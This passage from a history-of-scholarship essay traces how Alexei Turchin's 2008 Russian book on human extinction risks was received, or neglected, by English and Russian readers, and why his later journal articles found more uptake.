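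The Institute's catalogue is weaker evidence of interest in the book. It lists the book beside Bostrom's own publications, although Turchin gave no affiliation with the Institute in his articles. The book was probably included because of Bostrom's foreword. The foreword also has its own entry, "Parenthetical Word", posted in December 2015 in the category "Uncategorised". This looks more like website maintenance than renewed interest in a seven-year-old book.

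### The attempt to reach English readers

The Lifeboat Foundation did more to promote the book, but it was hardly independent of Turchin, who had a profile among its advisers and announced the Lulu edition on its blog himself. The profile included an invitation to read the book, with a warning that it was in Russian. English-speaking visitors could learn there that the book existed, but few could have read it.

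Turchin wrote years later that his attempts to translate the book "didn't work well" and that he was slowly turning its content into articles, although an English text was already on sale through Lulu and free on Scribd. He might have meant that the English was poor, that the translation was never finished to his satisfaction, or that nobody read it. In any case, he didn't think that putting an English text on sale had been enough.

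The radio message from space is the clearest example of an early idea that Turchin later developed in English. He turned it into a journal article in 2018, and wrote a companion article comparing several dangers from extraterrestrial intelligence. The American magazine Bookforum listed the companion article and his article on prevention in a round-up of writing on catastrophe, together with Bostrom's work on how new inventions could make the world vulnerable.

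In 2008 Turchin was explaining English-language ideas to Russians, and by 2019 he was also reporting Russian news to English readers. In *Russian x-risks newsletter, summer 2019*, Turchin (2019) argued that Russia combined advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk. He wrote that it had ten times as many air and car accidents as developed countries, so a future global catastrophe might well be connected with Russia. Yet most work on preventing one took place in the West, especially in the United States, Britain and Sweden.

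### Who cites the book, and who cites the articles

No English-language research paper is known to cite the 2008 book. It appears in the Future of Humanity Institute's catalogue, but only as a listing. Baum left it out of his 2011 reading list, and even Turchin did not cite it in his 2018 classification of AI catastrophes with Denkenberger.

At least two English works use the later articles. The Stanford article on cascading risks cites Turchin and Denkenberger's work on AI scenarios, and Chin discusses the two axes of their 2018 classification. This evidence is limited, but it is consistent with Turchin's decision to write articles. His ideas became easier to find once they were in journals, under titles that each described one subject.

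A search for citations of the book under one spelling and one year could easily miss some, because English sources spell Turchin's first name in two ways and the Russian text and the paperback have different dates. Citations of the free copy may also omit the publisher.

Histories of the field would show whether later scholars thought the book mattered. Two such histories are Beard and Torres's, which is connected with Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, and a history of AI safety by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone with Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*. It is not yet clear whether either mentions Turchin, so neither can count as evidence that the field remembered or forgot him. If the history of AI safety omits him, that would be little evidence of what scholars thought of the rest of his book, which covers many other dangers.

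Turchin eventually had closer personal contact with the English-language field than the citations suggest. A 2019 article on the long-term future of civilisation, led by Baum, had more than a dozen co-authors, including Turchin, Sotala and the economist Robin Hanson. By then he was clearly part of the field, but as a colleague and a writer of articles rather than as the author of a widely read book.

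### Readers in Russia

Russian readers faced no language barrier, and the book appeared in a respectable series, "Dialogues about the Future", which belonged to a centre for the study of civilisations and regions at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for African Studies. A Russian academic journal reviewed Pride and Korotayev's volume from the series, but no such review of Turchin's book is known.

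Medvedev, who had studied the management of science and technology in the Soviet period, welcomed that volume for bringing several disciplines together. He thought some of its conclusions were asserted more than argued, and hoped the series would cover the future more fully. He picked out life extension, globalisation, population and the role of intelligence in the development of society, but not extinction or hostile AI. Academic readers of the series could evidently be interested in transhumanism without taking up Turchin's subject.

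Nazaretyan did write about the survival of humanity, but he saw human aggression as the main danger. His "law of techno-humanitarian balance" holds that the more powerful a society's tools and weapons become, the better its values and customs must restrain people from using them destructively, and that societies that fall behind destroy themselves. As a remedy, he proposes an international programme of education that would weaken loyalties to one group against another. A machine that kills people while pursuing a badly chosen goal hardly fits the theory, because its makers could be peaceful and well educated.

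Nazaretyan also distinguished a menace, which is anything that could do harm, from a danger, which depends on how ready people are to meet it. People may have more accidents at home than outside because they relax there, even though there is less to threaten them. Turchin's lists mostly cover menaces. Nazaretyan's distinction would have been a useful addition, since a well-known risk can be less dangerous than a smaller one that nobody is watching.

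Nazaretyan cited Martin Rees and the American computer scientist Bill Joy for warnings about new technology. He wrote the paper for a Swedish foundation, so he may have preferred sources that foreign readers could check, but his references include six works in Russian, two of them his own. His omission of Turchin's book is modest evidence that it had not become a standard source even among Russians who wrote about the same century.

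Later Russian writing shares some of Turchin's concerns. Uchaev (2021), in *The Anthropocene Consensus*, argues that the risk of a global existential catastrophe is higher than ever before, and that ideas and mentality are the main obstacles to international cooperation against it. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020), in *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Problem of Culture"), wrote about AI as part of a wider project on how the world develops. By 2020 a Russian writer could have met these subjects in hundreds of places, so neither work is evidence that Turchin's AI argument spread in Russia unless it borrows something specific from him.

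### Why the book had so little uptake

The language barrier explains the book's slow initial reception among English readers better than it explains why they later did not cite it. The Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* apparently came out about two years before Turchin's paperback, so English readers already had a large book on the subject. But they could also have read Turchin's for free during most of the years in which they did not cite it.

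The language barrier also worked in only one direction. Explaining why he wrote his newsletter in English, Turchin said that 90 per cent of his Russian friends could read the language. Russians interested in human extinction could therefore read Bostrom and Yudkowsky directly, which may be one reason his book had less effect in Russia as well.

The evidence for a poor translation is mostly indirect. The main piece is Turchin's own verdict, which is ambiguous. The odd English title of Bostrom's foreword suggests that nobody fluent in both languages checked the catalogue entry, though the mistake may not be Turchin's. His comments on English forums are easy to follow but contain frequent grammatical errors. A whole book in that style would be tiring, especially for a reader who had no other reason to trust it.

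Turchin had publishers in Russia but self-published the English edition. A commercial or university publisher would have supplied an editor, and probably reviewers and library copies. Self-publication can't be the whole explanation, because Baum was willing to list unpublished drafts. LessWrong readers also gave detailed criticism of maps that Turchin had posted online, though a book takes much longer to read than a map.

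Turchin's lack of an academic post probably mattered less. His 2018 article on prevention listed only a life-extension foundation and his own startup as affiliations, but Bookforum linked to it. Yudkowsky is a stronger counterexample, because he had no university position either and the Oxford collection published both of the papers that Turchin had translated. A post would have helped Turchin find a publisher and perhaps a better translator, but a writer without a post could still become central to the field.

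The later articles differ from the book in too many ways to isolate one cause. Turchin wrote them in English from the start, they were shorter, journals published them, and Denkenberger, who has held university posts, co-wrote several. But the articles show that Turchin could find English readers without an academic post of his own.

The most convincing explanation for the neglect of the book's AI argument is that it overlapped with existing work. Turchin had translated his main English sources himself. English readers who wanted to know how an AI might destroy humanity could read Yudkowsky in the original, in a book from a famous press, and had little reason to choose Turchin unless they knew that he added something.

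The same explanation fits his interest in how risks combine poorly. Tonn and MacGregor published "A Singular Chain of Events" only in 2009, and Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra's study of double catastrophes followed in 2013, so readers of English had far fewer alternatives in 2010. Turchin himself thought this part of the book was crucial. But readers of English already had surveys of extinction risks, and the book's title gave them little reason to expect anything else from it.
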